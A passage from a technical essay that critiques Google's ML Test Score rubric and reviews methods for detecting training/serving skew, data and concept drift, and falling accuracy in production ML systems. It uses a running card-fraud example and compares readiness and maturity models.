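A team can avoid some of these problems by publishing all four totals next to the score. The card company would then see that monitoring was its weak section, and the infrastructure engineer's work would be visible. GitLab's *Introduce Test Health Index*, a proposal for ordinary software, gives each group three separate scores out of 100 and never combines them, because the things they count have no common unit. Taking the minimum of the four totals avoids adding unlike things together, but it still compares them. Nobody has shown that 3 points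 of data testing are worth as much as 3 points of monitoring, as this comparison assumes.

### Equal points for unequal tests

Breck and colleagues weight all 28 tests equally, arguing that the tests' relative importance depends on a team's priorities. They also argue that every test is valuable and that work on one often makes another easier. For example, if the fraud team logs a sample of live payments to check for training/serving skew, it can also send that sample to human raters.

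The tests vary widely in effort, though. An alert on the first NaN may take a few lines of code. To check for skew, the fraud team has to record the feature values that the live model received, weeks later match each payment with its row in the training table, and compare the values. Each test is worth one point, so a team in a hurry to raise its monitoring total has good reason to start with the NaN alert. But Breck and colleagues describe the skew test as perhaps the most important on the list, and the least implemented.

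Good infrastructure therefore can't make up for poor monitoring, but tests within a section can make up for each other. For example, a team with no check on live predictions can earn the same points with an alert on memory use. No fixed set of weights would suit every team, but a team could keep the equal points and also name a few tests that its system must pass whatever the score.

### What the number measures

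Suppose the card company now automates four monitoring tests. It compares each payment's features in training and serving, and it raises alerts when the model is too old, when invalid numbers appear and when responses are slow. The other sections each have at least 4 points, so the company's score is 4, within the band for mission-critical systems.

Then the database team switches from dollars to cents. The comparison finds no difference, because the live server and the training table both take the same wrong amounts from the database. The model is less than a week old, its numbers are valid and it responds quickly, so none of the four alerts fires and the company keeps declining grocery purchases. The company scored 4 without automating the check of inputs against the schema or the check on live predictions.

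Having the right test may not be enough either. Suppose the fraud team adds an alert that fires if more than a fifth of payments exceed the schema's limit of 10,000. If only a tenth of purchases cost over $100, the alert won't fire after the switch to cents, yet it earns the same full point as an alert on the median. An alert that fires every morning for no reason, until the staff stop reading it, also earns the full point. Breck and colleagues tell teams to tune their alert thresholds carefully, but the score doesn't depend on whether they do.

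The score also doesn't depend on how often a system fails. A model that uses three inputs from its own team's database may run for years with little testing, while one that uses fifty inputs from outside companies may break every month despite a score of 4.

Breck and colleagues present the score as a measure of "how ready for production" a system is. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of research on the subject, describes it more modestly as a measure of how well a system is tested. Even that slightly overstates what the score covers, which is the kinds of test a team performs and whether it has automated them. Some of the tests also require judgement to score. For example, it isn't clear what automating the test that new features go live quickly would mean, so two assessors could reasonably disagree. Breck and colleagues don't report whether two interviewers would give the same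 system the same score.

"The ML Test Score" gives only brief evidence for its bands. It reports that the descriptions were calibrated against a number of ML systems inside Google, and that the results generally agreed with "other qualitative perceptions of those systems". This agreement is a useful check against absurd results, but those perceptions may have come from the same experience that produced the list of tests. Nobody compared the scores with records of outages or bad predictions.

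Such a comparison is possible in principle. In *ProdPilot*, Khalid, Asif and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that checks web applications against 50 rules, such as keeping passwords out of the source code. To estimate whether a project will deploy successfully, they trained a model on the outcomes of 684 real deployments instead of treating compliance with the rules as a stand-in for success. On projects kept out of training, the model's ROC AUC was 0.909, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 91% of the time.

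Recording whether a web application starts is much easier than recording whether a fraud model makes good decisions. Still, researchers could test whether ML systems with higher scores have fewer incidents by scoring a few hundred systems and counting the incidents in each over the next year. They would have to adjust for the number of inputs and users, and for teams with better monitoring noticing more of their own failures.

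Evidence in this field is often limited. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources presenting an approach or tool for monitoring ML systems. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled evaluations, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

### Interviews with 36 teams

Breck and colleagues tried the rubric on real systems in structured interviews with 36 teams from across Google. No more than 80% of the teams had adopted any one test, even though Google's engineers value rigorous testing. But for most tests, at least half the teams earned some points. Breck and colleagues conclude that teams find these practices worth doing. This level of adoption is fair evidence that the list is realistic, although a popular practice can still be ineffective.

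The published results give only the average score for each test. An average of 0.5 could mean that every team runs the test by hand, or that half the teams have automated it and the rest don't run it. The averages also don't show how the teams scored overall. If one system has 6 points for data and 1 for monitoring, and another has the reverse, both sections average 3.5, but neither system scores more than 1 overall.

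Integration tests of the whole pipeline were much less common than most of the other tests. Teams that had them often tested serving but not training, partly because training tended to be a loose collection of scripts and manual steps. Skew had caused production problems for a wide range of teams, yet monitoring for it was less common than that would suggest. Many teams used canary releases, usually because their release software already made it easy. Convenience seems to have influenced adoption at least as much as importance did.

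The individual conversations are more persuasive than the averages. One team discovered that a thousand-line code file that created its model's input features had no tests. Even if the code was simple, a file that long probably contains bugs, and simple unit tests could have caught some of them.

Another team, which ran a global service, realised during the interview that it could not tell whether predictions were poor in a particular country. It relied heavily on its staff's own use of the product, which does little to protect users who are unlike the staff.

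A third team worked on speech. When the interviewers asked about inclusion, the team confidently said that its system could not be biased because "we just get vectors of numbers". They then asked whether the team had checked how well the system worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and whether it had hired a diverse group of people to rate the results. After a long pause, the team agreed that it had not considered these possibilities and said it would address them.

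The speech team said it had already thought about bias, and if it had filled in the rubric alone, it might well have given itself half a point. The gap emerged only when someone outside the team asked a follow-up question. A company that replaces the interview with an online form may therefore get higher scores but learn less.

Several teams also assumed that somebody else would notice their problems. Some got their features from a much larger service and expected its engineers to find any faults in the data. But a small team may have requirements that the larger team never checks, such as the fraud team's need for amounts in dollars. Others supplied predictions to a larger system and expected its engineers to notice bad ones. But a small system's errors can disappear in the larger system's normal variation, and engineers who do notice them need to know whom to call.

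Some benefits had little to do with scoring. A few teams first heard of Facets, a Google tool for visualising data, from an interviewer. One team decided to test its feature code after discussing the danger of skew, and others automated checks they had been doing by hand. Breck and colleagues don't say how many of these plans the teams carried out, or whether failures became rarer afterwards.

### The score as an incentive

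Technical debt is hard to quantify, so a manager may struggle to justify a repair over a new feature. Breck and colleagues wanted to give teams a number they could measure and improve. Varanovich reports using the score to compare teams, decide which infrastructure to build first and resist launching systems that worked only in demonstrations. He gives no scores or failure counts, so this is only a manager's testimony that the score was useful.

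The approach was modelled on Test Certified, an earlier Google programme for ordinary software. Google's *Testing Overview* describes the programme's five levels, each of which a team could reach within a quarter. To reach the first level, a team had to set up a continuous build, track how much of its code the tests covered, sort its tests by size, identify the unreliable ones and create a set that ran quickly. By the fifth level, all tests were automated and the fast ones ran before every code change. An internal dashboard showed every team's level, and teams soon competed with one another.

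Google says the programme helped more than 1,500 projects improve their testing culture. That figure counts participation and doesn't directly measure bugs. The company was also teaching testing to new employees and posting advice in its toilets, so it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the levels.

In 2015 Google replaced Test Certified with an automated approach. Its current tool, Project Health, continuously collects dozens of measurements, such as test coverage and how long tests take, and rates each project from 1 to 5. A second-hand account, Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Google's Project Health Metrics and Practices for Pre‑Release Code Quality*, says that Test Certified required laborious manual evidence and that many projects had stalled at the middle levels. It adds that Project Health, like the ML test score, uses the lowest of its component scores. If that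 account is right, the ML test score still requires the kind of manual work that Google found laborious in Test Certified, because somebody has to judge 28 assertions by hand.

A public score can also encourage teams to collect points without improving much. The fraud team could generate a schema from the current payments table, send alerts to an address that nobody reads, and claim a point for each. It could also run a test by hand once, circulate the result and keep the half point indefinitely, since the rule sets no expiry date. Breck and colleagues report no cases of this, but their interviewers could question doubtful claims, and nobody does that when a team scores itself to move up a dashboard.

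A system can also earn points from the platform it is built on. Breck and colleagues scored a hypothetical system that used Google's TFX platform and followed its standard recommendations, such as those for introductory data analysis. The system already rated as "reasonably tested", which requires at least 2.5 points in every section. They had not yet measured any real systems on the platform.

They see this as an argument for shared platforms, since many teams benefit when one group builds a difficult test such as skew monitoring. For a company with twenty models, that is probably a better investment than having twenty teams write the same test. But a platform can't determine on its own that card payments should be in dollars, and a team would still earn the point for a schema based on a table that mixes dollars and cents.

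## Detecting skew, drift and falling accuracy

To set up alerts on bad inputs or bad predictions, a team has to decide what to compare and how large a difference should trigger an alert. For a card payment, let X be the four features (amount, country, hour and recent payments), Y the label and Ŷ the model's score. P(X) is the distribution of the features, meaning how often each combination occurs. P(Y | X) is the probability of fraud for a payment with given features.

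Data drift is a change over time in P(X), concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), and prediction drift is a change in P(Ŷ), the distribution of the scores. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of monitoring research, uses these definitions but calls data drift "feature drift". *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions, though the name suggests a change in the true labels.

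Training/serving skew exists when the value of a feature computed for training differs from the value computed in serving for the same payment. It doesn't depend on time, so it can be present from the day of launch. Engineers also use "skew" loosely for any mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives, and the cents fault is skew only in this looser sense.

### Four changes at the card company

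In a normal month, 50% of the card company's payments are under $30, 30% are between $30 and $70, and 20% are above $70. In December people buy presents, and the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%. P(X) has changed. But if a $120 payment to a toy shop is just as likely to be fraudulent as it was in June, P(Y | X) is the same and the model's scores are as good as before.

Concept drift can happen with almost no data drift. In March, for example, thieves start using stolen cards to buy $40 gift cards at supermarkets, one per stolen card per day, in the late afternoon. These payments have inputs similar to those of a family's grocery shopping, so the model gives them the same low scores. There are too few of them to shift a graph of the inputs, but the probability that a $40 supermarket payment is fraudulent has risen, say from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000.

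When the database team switches to cents, the recorded amounts change even though customers shop as before. For such cases, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the true features, X, from the recorded ones, X*. The population determines X and the label, Y, and the data pipeline turns X into X*. After the switch, the distribution of X* changes, and so does the relation between X* and fraud, because a recorded 150 now means $1.50. You can't tell from a graph of recorded amounts whether the customers or the pipeline changed.

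The table adds the earlier case of skew in the strict sense, in which only the live server counts declined attempts.

| Case | Recorded features | Probability of fraud for given true features | Scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December shopping | Amounts rise | Unchanged | Still good | None |
| Gift-card fraud | Almost unchanged | Higher for some payments | Too low for those payments | Retrain once labels arrive |
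| Dollars to cents | Amounts rise a hundredfold | Unchanged | Badly wrong | Repair the data |
| Mismatched payment counts | Differ between training and serving | Unchanged | Wrong for some cards | Make the two programs agree |

An alert based only on the amounts could therefore fire in December, when nothing is wrong, and fail to fire in March, when thefts are going undetected.

### Measuring accuracy with late labels

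The direct way to detect falling accuracy is to compare predictions with labels. Labels are often late or missing, and every other method is a substitute for use in those cases. As Leest and colleagues (2026) point out, a bank may learn of a loan default only months after its lending decision, and a subscription service may have to wait through a period of inactivity before it knows that a customer has left.

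Because the card company waits eight weeks for labels, the accuracy it measures today is the model's accuracy from two months ago. It can detect a change sooner by using early labels. Suppose that 40% of disputes normally arrive within two weeks of the payment, and that a typical week's payments have produced 400 disputes by then. If the first week of March has produced 600, fraud has probably risen by about half, and the company learns about the gift-card fraud six weeks earlier. This estimate assumes that customers report fraud as quickly as before, but a $40 supermarket charge is easy to overlook on a statement, so the early count may be too low.

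Even when labels are available, a team needs time to distinguish a real decline from an ordinary bad week. *DriftGuard* (2026) measured this delay in supply-chain forecasting. A detector that monitored only the forecast errors caught 92% of the drifts but took 12 days to confirm them. A combination of several detectors caught 97.8%, after an average of 4.2 days.

Breck and colleagues also recommend checking for statistical bias, the average prediction minus the average outcome. If the average score is 0.004 and 6 payments in 1,000 prove fraudulent, the bias is −0.002 and the model is underestimating fraud. Calibration is stricter, because it requires the share of frauds to match the score at every score level.

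Overall bias can be zero because errors cancel, such as when scores are 0.002 too high in shops and 0.002 too low online, so a team should also check bias on slices of the data. A model that gave every payment a score of 0.004 could also have zero bias, even though it couldn't distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. Breck and colleagues therefore treat bias as a warning sign, but its absence as only weak evidence that a model works.

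Before any labels arrive, the company can compare the average score with the usual fraud rate. After the switch to cents, the average might jump from 0.004 to 0.2 within minutes, which a real increase in fraud could not plausibly explain. This check would miss the gift-card fraud, which doesn't change the average score.

Because declined payments never get labels, the company can check calibration only for scores up to 0.9. It could approve a random 1% of the payments above that score and wait for disputes, but it would lose money on the fraudulent ones.

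### Matching live features with training features

To check for skew, a program joins the logged live features to the training features, using an identifier that the server attaches to each prediction. Breck and colleagues recommend tracking how many features have mismatches and, for each one, how many examples are affected.

Suppose the fraud team joins 100,000 payments this way. Amount, country and hour match in every row, but the count of recent payments differs in 3,100. An engineer looks up the cards in those rows and finds that every one had a declined attempt that day, which suggests that the training and serving code treat declined attempts differently. The team can run the training code on yesterday's payments without waiting eight weeks for labels, because computing features doesn't require them.

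New features are a common source of skew. When a team adds one to a running system, the old training examples lack it, so the team fills in past values from other stored data, often with separate code. For example, if the fraud team adds the type of shop as a feature, the live value might come from the payment terminal and the past values from a business register. A pharmacy counter inside a supermarket could then be listed as a pharmacy in one source and a supermarket in the other.

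A simpler check compares summary statistics of the two tables, such as the minimum, the average and the share of missing values, without joining any rows. It misses errors that cancel out. If the live server counts three payments for one card and two for another, and the training program reverses those counts, the averages are the same.

A joined comparison should find no differences apart from rounding. Drift has no such natural limit, because customer behavior always varies from week to week.

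### Measuring how far the inputs have moved

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) says that the data validation system Google described in 2019 checks each row against types and loose bounds, and also measures the distance between feature distributions. Zinkevich and colleagues, who built the system, credit it with catching errors early, improving models through better data and saving engineers hours of debugging. But a schema can't show whether a shift among permitted values matters, such as a change in amounts in December that leaves every amount within bounds.

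The population stability index, or PSI, measures such shifts. A team divides a feature's range into buckets and computes the share of values in each bucket for a reference period, eᵢ, and for the current period, aᵢ. Then

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

The card company's three buckets have reference shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and December shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first bucket contributes (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.8), or about 0.022. The second contributes nothing, and the third contributes (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(1.5), or about 0.041. The PSI is the total, about 0.063. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no significant change. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) gives 0.2 as the standard industry threshold for an alert.

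After the switch to cents, almost every payment above 70 cents lands in the top bucket. If the shares become 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99, the PSI is about 4.75. For the gift-card fraud, the PSI is practically zero. A threshold of 0.2 on the amounts therefore works correctly for December and the cents fault but misses the fraud.

PSI ignores any movement within a bucket. If every payment above $70 doubled, each bucket's share would stay the same and the index would be zero. The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance, does measure this movement. It is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every payment rises by $5, the distance is $5. If the average payment is $50 and every amount is multiplied by 100, the distance is $4,950. But because the distance is in the feature's own units, a threshold chosen for a feature in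 dollars can't be reused for one in hours.

### Statistical tests and false alarms

A two-sample test offers a more principled threshold. It estimates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. The team raises an alert when the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In December, the share of payments under $30 falls from 50% to 40%, and the share under $70 falls from 80% to 70%, so the largest gap is at least 10 percentage points.

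The gap needed for an alert depends heavily on the number of records. At the 5% level, it is roughly 1.36 × √(2/n) for two samples of n records each. With 200 payments on each side, the gap has to exceed about 13.6 percentage points, so the test could easily miss the December change. With a million on each side, a gap of about 0.2 points triggers an alert, such as a change from 50% to 50.2% in the share of payments under $30. A large company sees real differences of that size every day, but they have no practical importance.

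False alarms also add up over features and days. Suppose a bigger model has 200 features and its team tests each one daily at the 1% significance level. When nothing has changed, the team should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alerts a day, or about 60 a month. If the features were independent, 87% of days would have at least one false alert. Features are often correlated, so false alerts tend to fall on the same days, but the average is still two a day.

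The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each of the 200 features at 0.005% keeps the chance of any false alert on a given day to 1% or less. It also makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 records in each sample, the gap needed for an alert rises from about 7.3 percentage points to 10.3.

Singh measured how often PSI raised false alarms over 30 simulated days, using a public table of personal and income data with 14 features. Each day's records were drawn from the same data, so there was no actual drift. With 50 records a day, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. The average fell to 29 days with 100 records, 12.2 days with 150, 1.6 days with 200 and zero with 300.

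Chance alone explains much of this. With ten buckets and a large reference set, random variation produces an average PSI of about 9/n for a sample of n records. For 50 records that is 0.18, already close to the threshold. Rare buckets can raise the PSI further. If a bucket that normally holds 2% of values is empty one day, the logarithm is undefined, so software typically replaces the zero with a tiny share. With a substitute of 0.0001, that bucket alone adds about 0.11 to the PSI.

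The KS test looks much better in Singh's results, with false alarms on fewer than one day in 30. That rate is suspiciously low, because 14 independent tests at the 5% level should produce a false alarm on about half of all days. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, yet the reported counts are identical with and without it. The software may have applied the correction in both cases. The PSI results don't depend on the correction, and they support a rule against using PSI with the usual threshold on fewer than about 200 records.

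### What the earlier studies found

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the best-known early comparison of detection methods. They used two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs, and altered the test sets by adding noise to some images, rotating some or removing part of one class. They then applied various statistical tests at the 5% significance level to samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

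The best method ran KS tests on the probabilities that an image classifier gave to each class, rather than on the pixels. It detected 19% of the shifts with 10 images, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. With 10,000 images, it detected every large shift but only 54% of the small ones. This is encouraging for teams with a working model, because they can look for drift in its outputs without building anything new. But the shifts were artificial changes to images, and a test on outputs can't detect the gift-card fraud, because the scores don't change.

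*Failing Loudly* also gives an example of harmless drift. One classifier learned to recognise objects photographed from one range of angles, then received photographs from the opposite side. The tests detected the change easily, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues even found very strong statistical evidence of a difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were random samples of the same data. The sixes lean slightly differently in the two sets, but this did not affect accuracy.

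They proposed a way to use a few labels to find out whether a shift is harmful. A second classifier learns to tell old data from new, and people label the examples that it most confidently identifies as new. If the original model is wrong on these, the shift is probably harmful. This required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the sample. The fraud team could do the same by phoning the holders of the 100 cards with the most unusual payments. It would discover the cents fault in an afternoon, and in December it would learn that the unusual payments were genuine toy purchases. It would still miss the gift-card thieves, because their payments aren't unusual.

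Shankar and colleagues worked on a far larger scale, with two Instagram pipelines that predicted whether a user would click on recommended media. Each had more than 20,000 features. Engineers at Meta, which owns Instagram, had previously set alerts for when the share of non-missing values in a feature dropped by more than 30%. The alerts raised so many false alarms that the engineers silenced them. With tens of thousands of features, some are nearly always broken, but most of these faults don't affect the predictions.

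The GATE method computes six statistics for each feature every day, including its mean, its share of non-missing values and the earth mover's distance from the day before. It converts each statistic into a z-score, the number of standard deviations from its average over the previous week. Next it groups correlated features and averages their z-scores, so that one audio bug doesn't trigger hundreds of separate alerts. Finally it compares the day with the most similar earlier days and raises an alert if it is far from even those. Comparing individual days helps with weekends and holidays, which a single average over past data would blur.

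Shankar and colleagues judged the methods by whether they flagged days on which models got worse, a much better standard than whether the data had changed. They set each method's threshold so that it caught 90% of the bad days, then measured precision, the share of alerts that were correct. Their best method's precision was 2.9 times that of an earlier method on one pipeline and 1.3 times on the other. A conference version, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, reports the same average improvement, 2.1 times. But the data cover only about a month for each pipeline. Under the strictest definition of failure, 17% of days on the first pipeline were bad, or about five days, so one alert that was right or wrong by chance could change the figures noticeably.

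They also found that the KS test gave many false alarms and that the earth mover's distance worked much better. They attribute the false alarms to outliers, saying that a few can make the KS gap large. This is doubtful for the standard test, because corrupting 1% of rows can separate the cumulative distributions by at most one percentage point. The size of the tables is a more likely cause, since with millions of rows the test flags even a one-point gap.

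### Estimating accuracy without labels

A drift alert doesn't measure how much accuracy a model has lost. *Suitability Filter* (2025) treats estimating accuracy on unlabelled data as a separate research problem from detecting shifts. One approach assumes that the model's confidence scores are accurate probabilities. If the card company declines 1,000 payments with an average score of 0.95, this approach estimates that about 950 were fraudulent.

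This method works as long as the model's scores are calibrated. The switch to cents breaks the calibration. The model then gives ordinary grocery purchases scores of 0.95, and the method still estimates that 95% of declines are correct.

Another approach, importance weighting, uses old labelled data to estimate the current error rate without new labels. Suppose the model was wrong on 1% of old payments under $70 and 3% of those above. In a normal month, 20% of payments are above $70, so the overall error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%. In December that share rises to 30%, so the estimate becomes 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.6%.

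The calculation assumes that the error rate within each group hasn't changed, which generally means that P(Y | X) hasn't changed. This assumption is reasonable for December but false for the gift-card fraud. The fraud barely changes the mix of amounts, so the estimate stays at 1.4% however much fraud gets through. The cents fault puts nearly all payments in the upper group, so the estimate rises to about 3%. The true error rate is far higher, because the grocery payments now in that group are very different from the old payments above $70.

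Leest and colleagues (2026) measured how much a wrong assumption distorts estimates of a model's performance. Their model predicted which subscribers would leave a music service, and they estimated its F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its predicted leavers who really leave. They first simulated a population with more inactive users. The estimate from importance weighting was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed.

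Then they simulated a fault in the pipeline that recorded zero activity for a random half of users. Importance weighting now had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 from assuming no change, because it treated active users with missing records as if they had stopped listening. A rival method, which assumes that only the records have changed, had an error of 0.05 on the pipeline fault but 0.41 when the users' behaviour changed. With both changes at once, each method did worse than assuming no change.

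Better ways of using a model's confidence make performance estimates more accurate, but large errors remain. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared methods on artificially shifted photographs. Estimates of sensitivity and precision were off by about 40 percentage points on average with the simplest use of the model's confidence, and by 8.5 points with the best combined method. A team can't rely on an estimate with an error of 8.5 points to detect a fall in precision from 90% to 85%.

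### How well drift signals predict lost accuracy

Many teams use drift as a stand-in for accuracy because they have nothing better. Leest and colleagues (2026), citing earlier studies of practice, report that drift measures correlate only weakly with losses of performance. For example, a failed database join that empties a whole group of columns may barely affect performance, while a short delay in updating one important feature can seriously reduce it.

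*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) lists failures that other substitutes miss in models that make risk decisions. A rise in the model's uncertainty can reveal a problem, but not when the model is confidently wrong. Disagreement between several models can reveal concept drift, unless all of them get worse in the same way. Rejection rates and the number of cases sent for manual review miss a slow decline that stays within the usual range. The paper concludes that no single signal detects every type of failure, which matches the card company's four cases.

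The most favourable recent result is for models that analyse and optimise computer code. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) describes Prom, a tool that checks each input individually instead of comparing whole distributions. On average, Prom flagged 96% of the inputs the model got wrong, but also 14% of those it got right.

This is good evidence that a drift signal can be closely tied to errors, but it is less clear whether such a signal would help the fraud team. If a model is wrong on 2% of 10,000 inputs, a tool with those rates would flag 192 of the 200 errors but also 1,372 correct predictions, so only about one flag in eight would point to a real mistake. Prom also did less well on a task with only two possible answers, like the fraud model's.

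*A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) summarises a comparison of three open-source packages, in which Evidently AI stood out for detecting drift in general, while NannyML was best at finding when a shift happened and how it affected accuracy. Once late labels arrive, a team can also check whether accuracy fell in the weeks with drift alerts, and drop the alerts that never coincided with a fall. Naveed and colleagues list validating such substitutes for measured accuracy as one of six priorities for future work.

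### Adding context to alerts

Some of the missing information is outside the model's data. Leest and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts which customers a website will lose. Visits from younger users suddenly drop, and a drift alert fires. If the site ran a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, nothing is wrong. If a competitor's flash sale drew younger users away, the model needs retraining. If somebody changed the format of the visit logs, the change calls for a repair. The statistics are the same in all three cases, but a team could tell them apart by checking a campaign calendar, news about competitors and the pipeline's error logs.

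They drew on 94 studies to list the kinds of context that monitoring can use, including planned events, expected seasonal patterns, known causes and effects in the business, and data lineage. Lineage is a record of which tables and programs produced each feature. At the card company, it would link the amount feature to a column in the payments database. An alert on Tuesday afternoon could then include a note that another team had changed that column an hour earlier. An alert in December could include the holiday and the size of last year's increase.

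Many organisations already use context, but informally. For example, an engineer decides that an alert should fire if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, but records the reason only in a chat thread or personal notes. Leest and colleagues want teams to record such knowledge in a shared form so that they can reuse it for other models. Their framework organises ideas from the literature, and the review doesn't measure how many false alarms it would prevent. Context can also mislead. If a campaign and a pipeline fault happen in the same week, an engineer who knows about the campaign may stop looking before finding the fault.

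The 2026 paper uses context to measure how a fault affects a model's accuracy. A pipeline can log facts about its operation, such as whether a database join succeeded, how old a stored table is, and which version of a program computed a feature. When these records reveal a fault, the team reproduces it on old data that already has labels. The fraud team could take last summer's payments, multiply the amounts by 100, run the model and count the mistakes. Within an hour, it would know roughly how many good payments the company was declining and how much fraud it was letting through.

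If the fault happened in December, the team would also reweight the old payments to match December's customers, using only features the fault hadn't touched. Comparing the model's accuracy on these payments with and without the fault shows how much a repair would gain. Suppose the model is right on 98.4% of the reweighted payments when amounts are in dollars and 61% when the fault puts them in cents. Repairing the fault would then raise accuracy by about 37 percentage points, so the team should do it before a repair that would raise accuracy by half a point.

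Leest and colleagues (2026) tested the method on twelve public datasets and three cases with time-ordered data, adding faults such as missing fields, stale tables and changed category codes. Separating changes in the population from faults in the pipeline generally improved the estimates of both current performance and the gain from repairs. In the main experiments, they assumed the team had already identified the fault, which may be the hardest part in practice. The fraud team can multiply old amounts by 100 only after somebody has noticed the new ones are in cents. Replaying old payments also won't reveal the gift-card fraud, because the thieves hadn't started it when those payments were made.

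## Other checklists, readiness levels and maturity models

The ML test score rates a single system by the tests its team runs. Among later lists, *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) rates how far a project has come from research idea to working product. Google Cloud's *MLOps* and Microsoft's *Machine Learning operations maturity model* rate a team's or whole organisation's machine learning operations (MLOps), meaning how it builds, releases and runs its models. Booking.com, the travel website, gives each of its systems both a score and a level.

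The lists also differ in how they combine answers. Some average them, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Others use gates, which hold back a project or release until it meets every condition on a list. *Your ML model passed every test* (Pandey, 2026) proposes a release process with six gates, each with a named owner and a pass/fail criterion.

| Approach | What it rates | How the answers combine | Who checks |
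|---|---|---|---|
| ML test score | One system | Lowest of four section totals | The team or an interviewer |
| Lavin and colleagues | The stage of a project | A gate at each of ten levels | A panel that changes with the level |
| Google Cloud | A team's process | Closest of three descriptions | Not specified |
| Microsoft | An organisation | Closest of five descriptions | Not specified |
| Booking.com's quality score | One system | Average over 25 attributes | Mostly a program, with some human review |
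| Booking.com's maturity level | One system | A gate at each of five levels | Mostly a program, with some human review |
| Pandey | One release | Six gates | Release software and named owners |

Pandey's gates require separate data for training and evaluation, good results on important slices, calibrated confidence scores, a suite of deliberately difficult cases, a plan for drift, and a canary release with a rollback the team has practised. The ML test score has no separate test for calibration or for the overlap of training and evaluation data. The switch to cents came between releases, but Pandey's drift gate would have required the fraud team to set alerts on the model's inputs and put someone in charge of them before the model went live. The list is one practitioner's opinion, and Pandey offers no data on how well it works.

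### A review at every stage

NASA uses readiness levels to describe how close a technology is to flight. Lavin and colleagues adapted the idea to machine learning with ten levels, numbered 0 to 9. At level 0, a project is a research question or a mathematical idea. By level 4, it works on real data from a possible application. At level 6, engineers bring the code up to product standard, and at level 7 they connect it to existing production systems. At level 9, the system is live. A team that starts from an existing model can enter at level 3 or 4, but it can't skip any levels after that.

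A project has to pass a review to leave a level. The review panel either promotes the project or lists the remaining tasks. At level 0, the only reviewer is the head of the research team. Engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Each review also includes the organisation's ethics checklist.

At level 7, the panel examines the data pipelines and test suites, and Lavin and colleagues recommend a scorecard such as the ML test score for this. They therefore establish when a team should fill in the rubric and who should read the result, but they don't set a pass mark.

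They also recommend metamorphic testing at this level, which checks how a model's outputs for several inputs relate to one another. The fraud team doesn't need to know the right score for any payment to require that a payment's score doesn't fall when the number of recent payments on the card rises from 2 to 20 and everything else stays the same. But this requirement is an assumption. A delivery firm may use one card dozens of times a day, so a high count on that card could be a sign of honest use.

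After launch, any change to a component sends the system back to level 7 or earlier. If the card company had counted the payments database as a component, the switch to cents would have led to a review. But the rule covers only changes that people recognise as changes to the system, and the database team didn't know that the fraud model used its data.

Lavin and colleagues support their framework with accounts of projects that used it. In one, a NASA camera network records meteors, and a model separates them from planes, birds and clouds. The level 4 panel, which included engineers, scientists and product managers, helped the team find and fix problems with imbalanced data. Lavin and colleagues think the team would probably have overlooked these problems otherwise. This is plausible, since outsiders' questions often exposed gaps during Google's interviews. But Lavin and colleagues are describing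 their own framework, and none of the accounts includes a similar project that didn't use it. They also accept that the full process may be excessive for simple uses, and compare it to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot".

### Levels of automation

Google Cloud defines maturity by how many steps of building and releasing a model are automatic. At level 0, which it calls the most common, data scientists do everything by hand and pass a finished model to engineers a couple of times a year. Nobody logs the model's predictions, so nobody can tell when they get worse. The engineers also have to recreate the features for the live server, which can cause skew between training and serving. At level 1, an automatic pipeline retrains and releases the model whenever new data arrive or performance drops. At level 2, building, testing and releasing changes to the pipeline are also automatic.

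Automation removes many chances for human error, but it can also spread a data fault faster. The level 1 pipeline checks new data before retraining. If the data break the schema, the pipeline stops so that people can investigate. If the values are permitted but their distribution has changed significantly, the pipeline retrains the model, because the shift suggests that the world has changed.

Suppose the card company has such a pipeline, with a schema that allows any positive amount. The ninth Sunday's training table contains the first payments in cents. Every amount passes the schema's check and the distribution has shifted sharply, so the pipeline retrains the model on a mixture of dollars and cents. It then compares the new model with the current one on test data. If the test data also include payments in cents, the new model may well score better, because the current model was never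 trained on any. The company could then release the new model without anyone having looked at the amounts.

Microsoft's maturity model has five levels, 0 to 4, and covers people and processes as well as technology. At level 0, data scientists, data engineers and software engineers work separately and release models by hand. Level 1 adds automatic builds and tests for the application's code, level 2 adds automatic and reproducible training, and level 3 adds automatic release. At level 4, a company collects detailed measurements from its live models and uses them to trigger retraining.

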